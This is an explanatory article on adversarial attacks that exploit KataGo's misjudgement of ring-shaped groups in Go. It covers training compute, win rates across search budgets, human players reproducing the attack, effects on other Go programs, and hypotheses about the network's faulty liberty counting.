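The full training run took 1.01 million games and 2,223 GPU-days, equivalent to about six years on a single V100 processor. The researchers used four newer types of processor and converted their running time to V100 time by measuring how quickly each type generated games.

Most of the compute went to the later part of training. The first 227 million steps, more than 40% of the run, took 164 GPU-days, or 7% of the total. After that, the opponents used more and more visits in their searches, and each visit required another evaluation by a network far larger than the adversary's. One evaluation by the 40-block June 2022 network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as one by the adversary's 6-block network.

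The extra training brought diminishing returns against any fixed opponent. Against the protected June 2022 network with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 64.6% of its games after 750 GPU-days, 94% after 1,206, and 95.7% at the end. The last thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points at this search budget, but they probably mattered more against deeper search, which the adversary was facing by then.

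In Wang and colleagues' paper, the adversary's training cost is 14% of KataGo's, while Tseng and colleagues give 10% for the same adversary. The attack did not become cheaper between the two papers. Both use 2,223 GPU-days for the adversary, but their estimates for the June 2022 network differ:

$$
\frac{2{,}223}{15{,}881} \approx 14\%, \qquad \frac{2{,}223}{21{,}681} \approx 10\%
$$

The first figure was a lower bound, because Wang and colleagues extrapolated from a stage of KataGo's training that used smaller networks and less search than later stages. If the training actually took more compute, the adversary's share was below 14%, as the second estimate implies.

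The share is much smaller in games than in compute. KataGo's network had needed 56.6 million games, and the adversary used less than 2% as many. The first paper estimates that each of the adversary's training games took about eight times as much compute as one of KataGo's, mainly because of the victim's long searches.

The adversary also needs little computing to play. About 300 of its 600 visits per move call KataGo's large network and the rest call the adversary's own small network, so choosing a move takes about as much computing as 300 KataGo visits. It can beat KataGo even when KataGo uses 4,096 visits, which is roughly 13 times as much computing per move.

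### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used a very similar method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) to measure how badly a game-playing program can lose to an opponent trained specifically against it. They too froze the victim and trained a new program to beat it, and the new program's search used the victim's policy to predict the victim's moves. In Go, they used the raw policy output for these predictions, as in the sampling variant, even though the victim itself ran 800 simulations per move.

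The researchers trained two victim programs with AlphaZero's method. The first learned its value estimates from the final results of games, and the second learned them from its own estimates 25 steps later. The attacker, trained directly against victims using 800 simulations, won about 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second. Yet the second was the better player, winning about 77% of the games between the two. A developer who compared them only by playing them against each other would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

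A curriculum also made a large difference here. Timbers and colleagues report that the attacker's win rate rose to "around 90%" when the victim's search grew in stages from 1 simulation to 800. But Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations.

Wang and colleagues varied the victim's network as well as its search, and after finding one weakness they blocked it and trained again. They chose a victim that anyone can download so that other people could check the result. AlphaZero is proprietary, and the version that Timbers and colleagues attacked had never played KataGo or a human, so its strength is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with older programs and with the former champion Lee Sedol, and estimated its strength as anywhere from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman.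 KataGo at 4,096 visits is well above that range.

*Approximate Exploitability* reports how often its attacker won at Go but does not describe the winning games, so it is unclear whether AlphaZero was also losing cyclic groups.

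## How often does it beat KataGo, from no search to ten million visits?

The original adversary wins every game against KataGo's June 2022 network when the network plays without search, about 97% of games when it uses 4,096 visits, and roughly three-quarters when it uses ten million. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports these results. It is the final version of a paper that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) first released as *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the games below. The anti-passing rule is the hard-coded limit that stops KataGo from passing too early.

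| KataGo's visits per move | Anti-passing rule | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | on | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 1 (raw network) | off | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3% to 96.9% |
| 4,096 | off | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1% to 98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
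| 10,000,000 | off | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

The team also tested other settings of KataGo's search budget, playing about 150 games at each. The adversary won less often as the budget rose, but up to 128 visits it won so often that simulating KataGo's search exactly did not improve its results.

The two rows at 4,096 visits confirm that the adversary does not depend on the seki weakness that the anti-passing rule creates. It won slightly more often with the rule off, though the difference of 1.6 percentage points is about as large a gap as chance alone would plausibly produce.

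### How much 50 games can tell

The last column gives Clopper-Pearson intervals, which Wang and colleagues also use in their graphs. For *k* wins in *n* games, the lower end of the interval is the true win rate *p* at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$
\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{\,i} (1-p)^{\,n-i} = 0.025
$$

The upper end is the win rate at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare. When the adversary wins every game, the upper end is 100% and the equation for the lower end shrinks to

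$$
p^{\,n} = 0.025
$$

For 1,048 games this gives *p* = 0.9965, so a perfect record over that many games is still consistent with losing about one game in 285.

With 50 games, the intervals are wide. The 72% result at ten million visits is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 58% to 84%, and the top of that range is higher than the adversary's score at one million visits. If the true win rates at one million and ten million visits were equal, chance would still produce a gap of ten points or more over 20% of the time, so these games don't show that the extra nine million visits helped KataGo. Both intervals lie entirely below the 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits, which shows that the adversary wins less often at these larger budgets.

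An appendix to the same paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7%, while Tseng and colleagues and the project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, both give 72%. The higher figure cannot come from 50 games, since 38 wins would be 76% and 39 would be 78%, so it must come from a different set, possibly 23 wins in 30. It is well inside the interval for 72%, and the argument holds with either figure.

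### Over an hour for each move

Ten million visits per move is far more than anyone would use in an ordinary game. Wang and colleagues cite a speed benchmark at which KataGo would need over an hour for each such move on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, 4,096 visits take about a second and a half, and one million take six minutes. ELF OpenGo used only 80,000 visits per move in its matches against top professionals.

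The time each move takes also explains why the team played so few games. The eight games at ten million visits on *Adversarial policies in Go* averaged 385 moves, about half of them KataGo's. At an hour a move, one such game would take a single consumer machine eight days, and 50 would take more than a year. Narrowing the interval around the 72% win rate to five points either way would take about 310 games.

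To finish in a reasonable time, the researchers ran KataGo with many search threads, which extend the same tree in parallel. They used ten threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, compared with one in most of their other games. Each thread has to choose its next position before the other threads' results are in, so for a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make the program weaker. The 72% may therefore overstate how often the adversary would beat a KataGo that examined ten million positions one at a time, although such a search would be too slow to run in practice. The size of the effect is unclear, but it could be small, since the evaluations pending at any moment are only about a ten-thousandth of the total.

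### How the headline figure grew

The first version of the paper, from late 2022, reported much weaker results for a different attack, the passing trick, in which KataGo passes too early and loses when the score is counted. According to the abstract, the adversary won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, and more than 50% when KataGo used enough search to be "near-superhuman".

The first version of the adversary won 54% of games against KataGo at 64 visits a move, using 4,096 visits a move itself. When it instead used 200 visits and simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won 49%. With 128 visits, KataGo won more than nine games in ten even against the exact simulation. The first version could therefore beat a strong KataGo, but it had no working attack on a clearly superhuman one.

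The passing attack later proved more fragile than it first seemed. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reported that the passing adversary won 80% of its games against KataGo with 32 visits. In the final version, they report that a passing adversary won only 15.3% against KataGo with eight visits. Simulating KataGo's search raised this to 87.8%, but the win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits.

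Revised versions followed from January 2023, and the final one came out in July 2023. In the title, "Superhuman" had replaced "Professional-Level", and the main result was now the cyclic attack, which won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. Most of the change comes from the switch to the new attack, since the old passing attack lost all 1,600 of its games against the network protected by the anti-passing rule.

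Longer training accounts for the rest. Some experiments in the final paper's appendices still use the adversary saved after 498 million training steps, which was weaker against search than the finished one. Tseng and colleagues describe the adversary improving little against a searching KataGo for a few hundred GPU-days, then improving abruptly when it found a strategy that also worked at high visit counts.

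One early sign of this jump was that the adversary's average margin of defeat against KataGo at 4,096 visits slowly shrank before its win rate rose. Someone who looked only at wins and losses could reasonably have concluded that search was a sufficient defence. The published win rates depend on when the researchers stopped training, so they are best read as a minimum for what this kind of attack can achieve against the June 2022 network.

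### Whether more search protects KataGo

KataGo would play perfectly with unlimited search, so enough search must defeat the attack. The practical question is how much each increase in visits lowers the attack's win rate.

To measure how much search repairs the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suggest increasing a program's search budget and comparing how fast its win rate rises against an attacker and against a copy of itself whose budget stays fixed. If it rises much more slowly against the attacker, search is doing little to repair the weakness. They applied the test to later, hardened programs, but the published figures allow a rough version of it for the June 2022 network.

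At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost about 36 games for every one it won. At ten million visits it lost about 2.6 for every win, so its odds improved 14-fold. Allowing for the small sample, the true improvement could be anywhere from 7-fold to 27-fold. Against ordinary opponents, going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits is worth about 834 Elo points on Wang and colleagues' estimate, or 148 points for each doubling of the budget. The step from 4,096 to ten million visits is a little over 11 doublings. If the trend held that far, KataGo's odds against a fixed copy of itself would improve by a factor of

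$$
10^{\,(148 \times 11.25)/400} \approx 14{,}000
$$

The trend probably doesn't hold that far, because the gains from search are likely to flatten out and the 1,024 threads also weaken KataGo somewhat. But even if the extra search added only half as many Elo points, KataGo's odds should improve about 120-fold. KataGo gains much less from search against this adversary than against an ordinary opponent.

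It is also uncertain how much of the 14-fold improvement comes from KataGo seeing the danger. Wang and colleagues name three other reasons why the adversary might win less often against a deeper search:

- The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the raw network, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.
- The adversary never trained against more than 131,072 visits, so a KataGo with a million or more is an unfamiliar opponent.
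- KataGo may simply build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better. The paper compares this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one.

There is good evidence that the adversary loses some games because it predicts KataGo's moves badly. The researchers played the 498-million-step adversary, at 200 visits a move, against the protected network at a range of search budgets. The adversary lost some games when it drew its predictions from the raw network, but won every game when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. KataGo's search was the same in both cases, so what had looked like better defence was the adversary failing to anticipate that search. The test covers only modest budgets because exact simulation takes far too much computation at larger ones.

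The team's Go expert examined the ten games that the adversary lost at 1,600 visits. In some of them, the adversary passed up a capture because it did not predict that KataGo would defend. It chose the right move once it simulated KataGo's search.

The idea that KataGo builds fewer rings has less support, since KataGo had built a ring or a near-ring in all ten of those games. It could still build fewer at a million visits or more.

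### Searching again from the losing positions

Wang and colleagues reran KataGo with more search on positions where it had made its fatal mistake, to take the adversary's play out of the comparison. They used ten games that KataGo had lost to the 498-million-step adversary at 1,600 visits. In each game, the Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then ran KataGo's search on that position with budgets up to 500,000 visits and recorded the move it ranked first.

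Many positions in these games allow moves that only delay the outcome, such as a threat that the opponent has to answer but that leaves the ring in the same danger. The expert therefore picked positions with fairly clear right and wrong moves, and counted delaying moves as inconclusive.

The researchers repeated the exercise on six positions with especially short traps. In these, only three moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save its ring and the ring's capture.

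| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six short traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

More search clearly helps KataGo in these positions. At 500,000 visits, which would take about three minutes on the hardware mentioned above, it finds a winning move in eight of the ten. The adversary isn't playing and the ring is already on the board, so none of the three alternative explanations applies. The improvement isn't perfectly steady. Between 50,000 and 100,000 visits, KataGo finds the right move in one new position but goes from a correct move to an inconclusive one in another.

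KataGo needs a surprising amount of search to find even traps that are only three moves deep, which an amateur can read without much trouble. It solved none of these six positions with 5,000 visits, two with 100,000, and five with 500,000. It still failed the last one with a million visits, but solved it with 2.5 million. KataGo misses these shallow traps because its search rarely explores moves that the network rates poorly.

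The sample is only ten positions, and the expert chose them for their clarity, which may have made them easier than average for a search to resolve. They also come from games against the weaker adversary. The finished adversary wins most of its games at one million visits, twice the largest budget in the table, so it must be setting traps that a search with any of these budgets would miss.

The finished adversary does appear to set deeper traps. In the samples of 25 wins described earlier, the average number of moves to capture rose from 6.36 for the weaker adversary against 1,600 visits to 8.36 for the finished one against ten million (p = 0.014). Part of that increase may only reflect that deeper traps are more likely to survive a deep search. Two extra moves make a trap much harder to find. If KataGo had to consider five plausible moves at each step, looking two moves further would multiply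 the number of lines by 25.

### One billion visits

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo one billion visits, a budget no one could use in a real game because a single move would take more than four days on the same consumer hardware. They tested it on five positions from randomly chosen games in which the finished adversary had beaten KataGo at one million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win.

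KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

The test used only positions that KataGo had already misplayed with a million visits, so it doesn't give the adversary's win rate against KataGo with a billion visits. In a full game, the billion-visit program would have had earlier chances to save the ring, when more moves would have worked, and it might have played one of those moves for other reasons. The sample is also small. KataGo failed in all five positions, but among games lost at a million visits, the true share in which a billion visits would fail at the last chance could be as low as 48%.

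Even 48% would be a bad result for search as a defence, because a thousandfold increase in computing would leave about half of the fatal mistakes uncorrected, when the capture is closest and should be easiest to see. The researchers conclude that more search makes KataGo more robust but cannot remove the weakness on its own without revolutionary progress in hardware. The evidence supports both conclusions. A defender who can run 500,000 visits a move has good reason to do so, especially against a weaker attacker, but should still expect to lose most games to the finished adversary.

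### The adversary's own search

The adversary needs very little search. Against the protected network at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits a move. More than 600 didn't help and may have made it play worse. At its largest search budget, KataGo examined nearly 17,000 positions for every one the adversary examined, and still lost 36 of the 50 games.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. That is plausible, since the network has already learned how to build the trap and search mainly helps it get the details right. By contrast, the passing adversary in the first version of the paper won moderately more often against KataGo at 64 visits as its own search budget grew, up to the 4,096 visits used for the 54% figure.

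Another possible reason extra visits don't help is that the adversary's search models KataGo as playing straight from the raw network. More visits make the estimate of a trap's value more precise but don't correct that assumption. The adversary may then pass over a safer move that a rougher search would sometimes have chosen.

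## Can human players use the attack, and does it beat other Go programs?

Strong amateurs can carry out the attack without a computer's help, and it works on several other Go programs besides KataGo. The best-documented human attacker is Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, who learned the method by studying the adversary's game records and then chose every move himself. His amateur rank of 6 dan is about equivalent to an international master in chess, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

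A human attacker also needs less access to the victim program than the trained adversary does, because the adversary runs the victim's network as part of its search. Pelrine saw only the moves his opponent played. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could therefore learn the attack on a free program and then use it against one they cannot run themselves.

### Pelrine's games against KataGo

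On the online server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot there. Its operator had no connection with the research team. The bot was ranked 9 dan, the highest rank on KGS, but it is unclear how many visits it used. Pelrine captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot won on points. Because he played only 15 games, his true win rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99.8%.

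Pelrine then gave the bot a head start of three, five and nine handicap stones, and won every time. Nine is the largest handicap in common use, and gives Black a stone in every corner, on every side and in the centre before White's first move. In Lantz's *go lives*, an August 2026 interview, the Go teacher Nate Morse values a full stone at about 14 points. Black would have played the first stone anyway, so nine stones amount to eight extra moves, or roughly 8 × 14 = 112 points. This is a rough estimate, because stones can reinforce or duplicate one another's effects. But a top human player with nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, according to *Human games*.

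Pelrine played White in the nine-stone game. By move 38 he was building the inside group, or bait, which was slightly harder than usual because the handicap stones already enclosed the area. By move 141 he had surrounded the ring, but his encirclement had many gaps. The bot could easily have made two eyes inside it or captured important white stones, but it did neither. By move 227 Pelrine had captured the ring and the bot had resigned.

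In one of the games without a handicap, Pelrine played Black and had loosely surrounded the ring by move 133. By move 189 the ring could no longer escape, although it still had several liberties. The bot resigned 48 moves later.

Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits a move, nearly 800 times the number at which Wang and colleagues consider the June 2022 network superhuman. KataGo was using b18c384nbt-uec, a newer network that David Wu, KataGo's creator, had trained for a tournament. It should be at least as strong as the June 2022 network. Pelrine had the inside group ready by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that the best move for KataGo, playing Black, was to complete the ring. KataGo's mistake was failing to defend the ring afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded it by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

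Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's work, at 100,000 visits. At move 95 of that game, he passed up a safe connecting move to try to encircle the ring. Leela Zero could still have survived at move 156 by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it lost the ring and resigned at move 199. Wang and colleagues do not report how many attempts he needed at 100,000 visits, so these two games show that a person can win against a program with that many visits, but not how often.

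### Other players and the press

Go players began working out the method from the published games soon after they appeared. In the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player described getting a KataGo bot to abandon a large group, but lost the game anyway because the bot was too far ahead elsewhere. Another posted a win against a bot using 50 playouts a move. A contributor to RobertJasiek's February 2023 thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* says a 5-kyu player had succeeded two months earlier, and this seems to be the player who posted the win. A 5-kyu player is an ordinary club player, many ranks below Pelrine. Fifty playouts is a small number, but KataGo with a recent network would still be stronger than most professionals at that setting.

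In early 2023, *Potential rank inflation on OGS* also included reports of people using the attack on the Fox server and against bots on the analysis site AI Sensei. A poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them nine stones. These reports are less reliable than Pelrine's games because the bots' settings are often unknown and people are more likely to post their wins than their losses. Still, they make it hard to argue that the attack depends on Pelrine's skill or inside knowledge of the research.

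The Financial Times reported Pelrine's KGS games in mid-February 2023. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* both presented the 14 wins as a defeat of KataGo, although his opponent was a customised version. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* called this the first human victory over a Go AI since Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016, which overstates the result because the forum player had already posted a win. Mezha.Media quotes Pelrine telling the Financial Times that the attack was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, which fits the experience of the forum player who captured the group and still lost.

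### The trained adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary, without further training, against two programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%, 95% interval about 3% to 12%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%, 95% interval about 1% to 8%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 rollouts, its equivalent of visits. Both programs are probably superhuman at these settings, because they won most of their games against the June 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits.

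The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. When Leela Zero or ELF chose a move that KataGo would have considered unlikely, the adversary's search had barely explored that move. The adversary had also trained only against KataGo, so it hadn't learned how to lead the other programs into forming a ring. Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that predicting the other programs' moves correctly would have taken a lot of extra software engineering, and he was not sure it would have helped. Wu thought the lack of training against these opponents was probably the main reason for the low win rates.

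Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The smaller search budget makes a direct comparison unfair, but a person has the advantage of adapting when an opponent replies unexpectedly.

A win rate of a few per cent is low, but still far higher than the adversary's ordinary playing strength could explain. On the Elo scale, a player who wins a share *p* of games is weaker than the opponent by

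$$
400 \log_{10} \frac{1-p}{p}
$$

points. For *p* = 3.5%, the gap is about 576 points. Wang applied this to the world's top player, then rated 3828. Someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would have a rating of about 3250, enough for the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than any human, so the same share of wins against them should require an even better player.

The adversary is nowhere near that good. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS over a month and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. It used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves against both people and the other programs, so this disadvantage can't explain why it did so badly against people but sometimes beat superhuman programs. A normal 17-kyu player would essentially never beat Leela Zero or ELF. Wang also confirmed that the adversary won by capturing rings, so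 the two programs didn't lose because of some unrelated blunder.

### Which other programs are vulnerable

Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that he had tested other programs in about 2020 or 2021, when the weakness first came to light. He tested Leela Zero, ELF and, he thought, MiniGo, and all of them misjudged rings in the same way. This was at least a year before the adversary exploited the misjudgement, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had used it to win games before then.

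The evidence varies considerably from program to program. FineArt and Golaxy are strong Chinese programs, and Sai and MiniGo are open-source.

| Program | Best evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Pelrine's wins at 4,096 and 100,000 visits, and eight wins by the adversary | *Human games*; Wang and colleagues |
| ELF OpenGo | five wins by the adversary, and successful attacks by other people | Wang and colleagues |
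| FineArt | successful attacks by other people | Wang and colleagues |
| Sai | successful attacks by other people | Wang and colleagues |
| Golaxy | misjudged test positions in a Bilibili video | *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* |
| MiniGo | misjudged test positions, as Wu recalled | RobertJasiek's thread |

The evidence is strongest for Leela Zero because the games and search budgets are public. Wang and colleagues report that people reproduced the attack against FineArt and Sai, but give no scores or settings. The project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy among the programs the attack works on. The Bilibili video shows only that Golaxy misjudges rings already on the board. An attacker would still have to get Golaxy to build one in a real game.

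### Against networks trained to resist

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included positions with cyclic groups, so it is now better prepared for a player who copies the original method. In 2024 Pelrine studied three newer attacks that trained adversaries had found, and tried each against KataGo's December 2023 network. He also attacked a transformer-based program that Tseng and colleagues had built and trained by self-play, without KataGo's extra positions. At the setting he played against, that program was about as strong as a top professional.

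| Attack Pelrine copied | Opponent | Visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | December 2023 network | 1 | won, after some failed attempts |
| Gift attack | December 2023 network | 256 and 512 | several attempts, no wins |
| Continuous attack | December 2023 network | 512 | won, after more than 20 attempts |
| Big attack | December 2023 network | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
| Cyclic attack | transformer program | 65,536 | won; the easiest of these attacks to carry out |

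In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. The superko rule then stops it from taking one back, which lets a dead group come back to life. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the project's website, describes how Pelrine managed this against the raw network. In some earlier attempts he had received the gift but was still too far behind to win. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the right shapes, but KataGo never gave him the stones.

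Tseng and colleagues suggest that the gift attack depends on a balance in the victim's search that people find hard to control. KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift, but not enough to find the disaster a few moves later. It will play elsewhere if there are bigger moves there, and if there are none, it will search the area more thoroughly and find the danger. The trained adversary won 91% of its games with this attack at 512 visits, probably because it can balance KataGo's search far more precisely than a person can.

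In a cyclic attack, the player wants KataGo to search the area around the ring as little as possible, and can also make the trap deeper. The continuous attack was still very difficult. It requires a particular pattern of cuts in the inside group, and in many of Pelrine's attempts, he completed every visible step but KataGo saved its ring in time.

Pelrine won by making his last threat look like an ordinary profitable move. At move 277, playing Black, he threatened to cut off a tail of white stones attached to the ring while also filling one of the ring's liberties. If KataGo, playing White, had connected the tail, it would have lost the entire ring. It played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo was still well ahead and could have saved the ring by capturing part of the inside group, but at move 280 it played elsewhere again. Pelrine's next move filled another liberty and made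 the capture of the ring certain.

KataGo also got the critical move wrong with 4,096 visits, so the trap was deeper than necessary against an opponent with 512. The trained adversary does not seem to use a double threat of this kind. Pelrine may therefore have missed some part of the adversary's method, or the adversary may exploit subtle errors that it can find only by querying the network.

The big attack, which uses a larger ring, was much easier. Pelrine had to make the inside group large enough for KataGo to form a big ring around it, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other groups. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would need more moves to capture one and would have to see the danger earlier. At move 232, KataGo could still have saved the ring by attacking his top-left group, which would have created a seki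 and given it time to capture another of the surrounding groups. It played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

Search budget alone does not reliably predict how precisely a person must play. The same network was harder to beat at 512 visits with the continuous attack than at 4,096 with the big one, and the transformer program was the easiest to beat despite having the largest budget. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since Pelrine won with the big attack in July 2024, about six weeks after he won with the continuous attack. One win for each is too few to tell how often a person would succeed.

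The published human wins appear to stop there, before KataGo's most recent networks. In his interview with Lantz, Morse said that the attack played no part in Shin Jin-seo's match win in July 2026. He also said that the obvious versions no longer work on KataGo. He gave no test games to support this, but it is plausible given how much trouble Pelrine had with the continuous attack in 2024. Morse expects that KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring.

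## Why does KataGo misjudge ring-shaped groups?

Nobody has fully worked out why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. The most detailed explanation comes from its developer, David Wu, who thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every group but counts the same liberties repeatedly when a group forms a ring. Experiments confirm that closing the ring changes the network's judgement, but no one has found the faulty count inside the network.

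### Counting the same liberties twice

KataGo's June 2022 network is convolutional. Each convolution computes new numbers for every point on the board from the numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information from further away therefore travels one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

Wu, posting as polytope in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, suggested that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along connected stones. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and passes the result to the other side. It does the same in the opposite direction. Adding the two arriving totals to a stone's own liberties gives the count for the whole group.

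Passing a running total of liberties from stone to stone works if there is only one route between any two stones in the group. In a ring there are two routes, so the total can keep circulating. Unless the total also includes a record of where its liberties came from, the network cannot detect when it is counting the same liberties again.

Here is a toy example, far simpler than the real network. Suppose 16 black stones form a ring around a three-by-three space, and the ring has six liberties left, each touching a different stone. Number the stones clockwise, and let *l(i)* be the number of liberties touching stone *i*. After *t* layers, the count at stone *i* is

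$$
C_i(t) = l(i) + \sum_{j=1}^{t} l(i-j) + \sum_{j=1}^{t} l(i+j)
$$

where the two sums are the totals that have arrived from each side. Take a stone that touches no liberty itself. After 15 layers, the total from each side has covered all 15 other stones, so each total is 6 and the count is 12. After 31 layers the count is 24. If the same 16 stones formed an open line with the same six liberties, the sums would stop at the ends of the line, and the count would stay at 6 however many layers followed.

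White needs six moves to capture this ring. A network that counted 12 liberties would play as if Black had six extra moves, which fits KataGo's tendency to play elsewhere while the adversary surrounds its group. Stopping the count after seven or eight layers would give roughly the right answer for this ring but could miss liberties at the far end of a long open group.

Wu describes two ways to count a group's liberties. The mathematically cleaner way is to collect all the empty points next to the group and count each once. He suspects the network instead learned to add up liberties stone by stone without turning back, correcting for points that several stones touch. The two methods agree on nearly every group that occurs in play. Counting a ring's liberties correctly requires extra memory for the points already visited, and programmers who forget to keep this record write code that miscounts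 rings in the same way.

Small rings should not cause trouble. A ring of stones around a single-point eye fits within the reach of a few network layers, and such eyes appear often in training.

### How well the counting theory fits

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether miscounting is the whole story, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems involving groups with inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his theory, since those problems contain no large loop. He had also edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself but the inside group stayed surrounded. This consistently removed the misjudgement, whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inside group.

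Wu was over 70% confident, but only in the general idea that KataGo misjudges these groups because it uses a convolutional network and had too few examples to learn from. He described the counting rule as a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

Some of KataGo's losses are hard to explain by miscounting alone. KataGo does not have to count every liberty itself, because its input already marks the stones of any group with one, two or three liberties, according to Wu's 2019 paper. Wang and colleagues explain that liberty counts were hard-coded because older Go programs sometimes missed the imminent capture of a very large group. Yet in the six short traps described earlier, only three moves separated KataGo's last chance from the capture. The adversary gets two moves in that time, so the ring would normally have had just two liberties left. The input marked that number correctly,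 and KataGo still played elsewhere. Either the later layers override the marked count, or something else led the network to rate the ring as safe.

Two other observations fit the theory only loosely. Partway through training, the adversary beat the raw network by capturing large groups, most of which were not rings, and counting around a loop cannot explain those captures. KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing in the annotated game, although a literal count along connected stones would have been correct. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a group as a complete ring. This is plausible because a strong player also treats stones as connected when nothing can stop them from connecting.

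The telephone comparison also simplifies KataGo's design. In an interview on the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published in edited form as *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says one of his first improvements was to let the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer. But a summary of the whole board does not show which liberties belong to which group, so the network may still have to count them along the stones.

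### Judging eyes in a loop

According to Tseng and colleagues' summary, Wu also thinks the network judges whether a group is alive by a local procedure that fails to carry over to larger groups. Wu gives an example involving eyes in the interview.

An eye is false if the opponent can threaten to capture part of the wall around it, forcing the owner to fill the eye to save those stones. Players often use the rule of thumb that an eye is probably false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

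The rule fails when the group forms a loop. Stones on opposite sides of the eye may look disconnected, but they connect around the rest of the loop, so the opponent cannot capture one side separately. Two apparently false eyes can then keep the whole group alive, a shape that Go players call a two-headed dragon. The shape confuses people at first, but Wu says they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. The network seems to need many examples to learn it.

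This example shows how a good local rule can fail on a loop, but it doesn't explain the attack. A network that relied on the diagonal rule would rate some living loops as dead, whereas KataGo loses because it rates doomed rings as safe. The broader idea of a faulty local procedure avoids both this difficulty and the one about marked liberties, but it is harder to test because it doesn't specify the procedure.

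### What changes inside the network when a ring closes

Wang and colleagues looked for the misjudgement in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every point on the board. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions in which only one contained a complete ring.

| Source of the position | Difference between the two boards | State of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | two adjacent stones swap colours | dead |
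| A researcher's game against KataGo | one stone changes colour | dead |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | one stone moves by one point | alive |
| Control, adapted from the same game | a change that does not affect the ring | already broken |

The two boards in the hand-built pair have the same score, best next moves, liberty count for each group, and living groups, yet many KataGo networks evaluate them very differently. This is the clearest evidence that the closed loop itself causes the error, because nothing else that matters to a player differs between them.

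The researchers also ran nine versions of KataGo's network, without search, on the position from the researcher's game. The versions were spaced about 250 million training steps apart, with the June 2022 network in the middle, and only the last two had trained on cyclic positions. All nine produced similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version's activations differed from the June 2022 network's, slightly at first and strongly from around layers 21 and 22. The versions without cyclic training differed much less, so ordinary training over a similar period does not explain the change.

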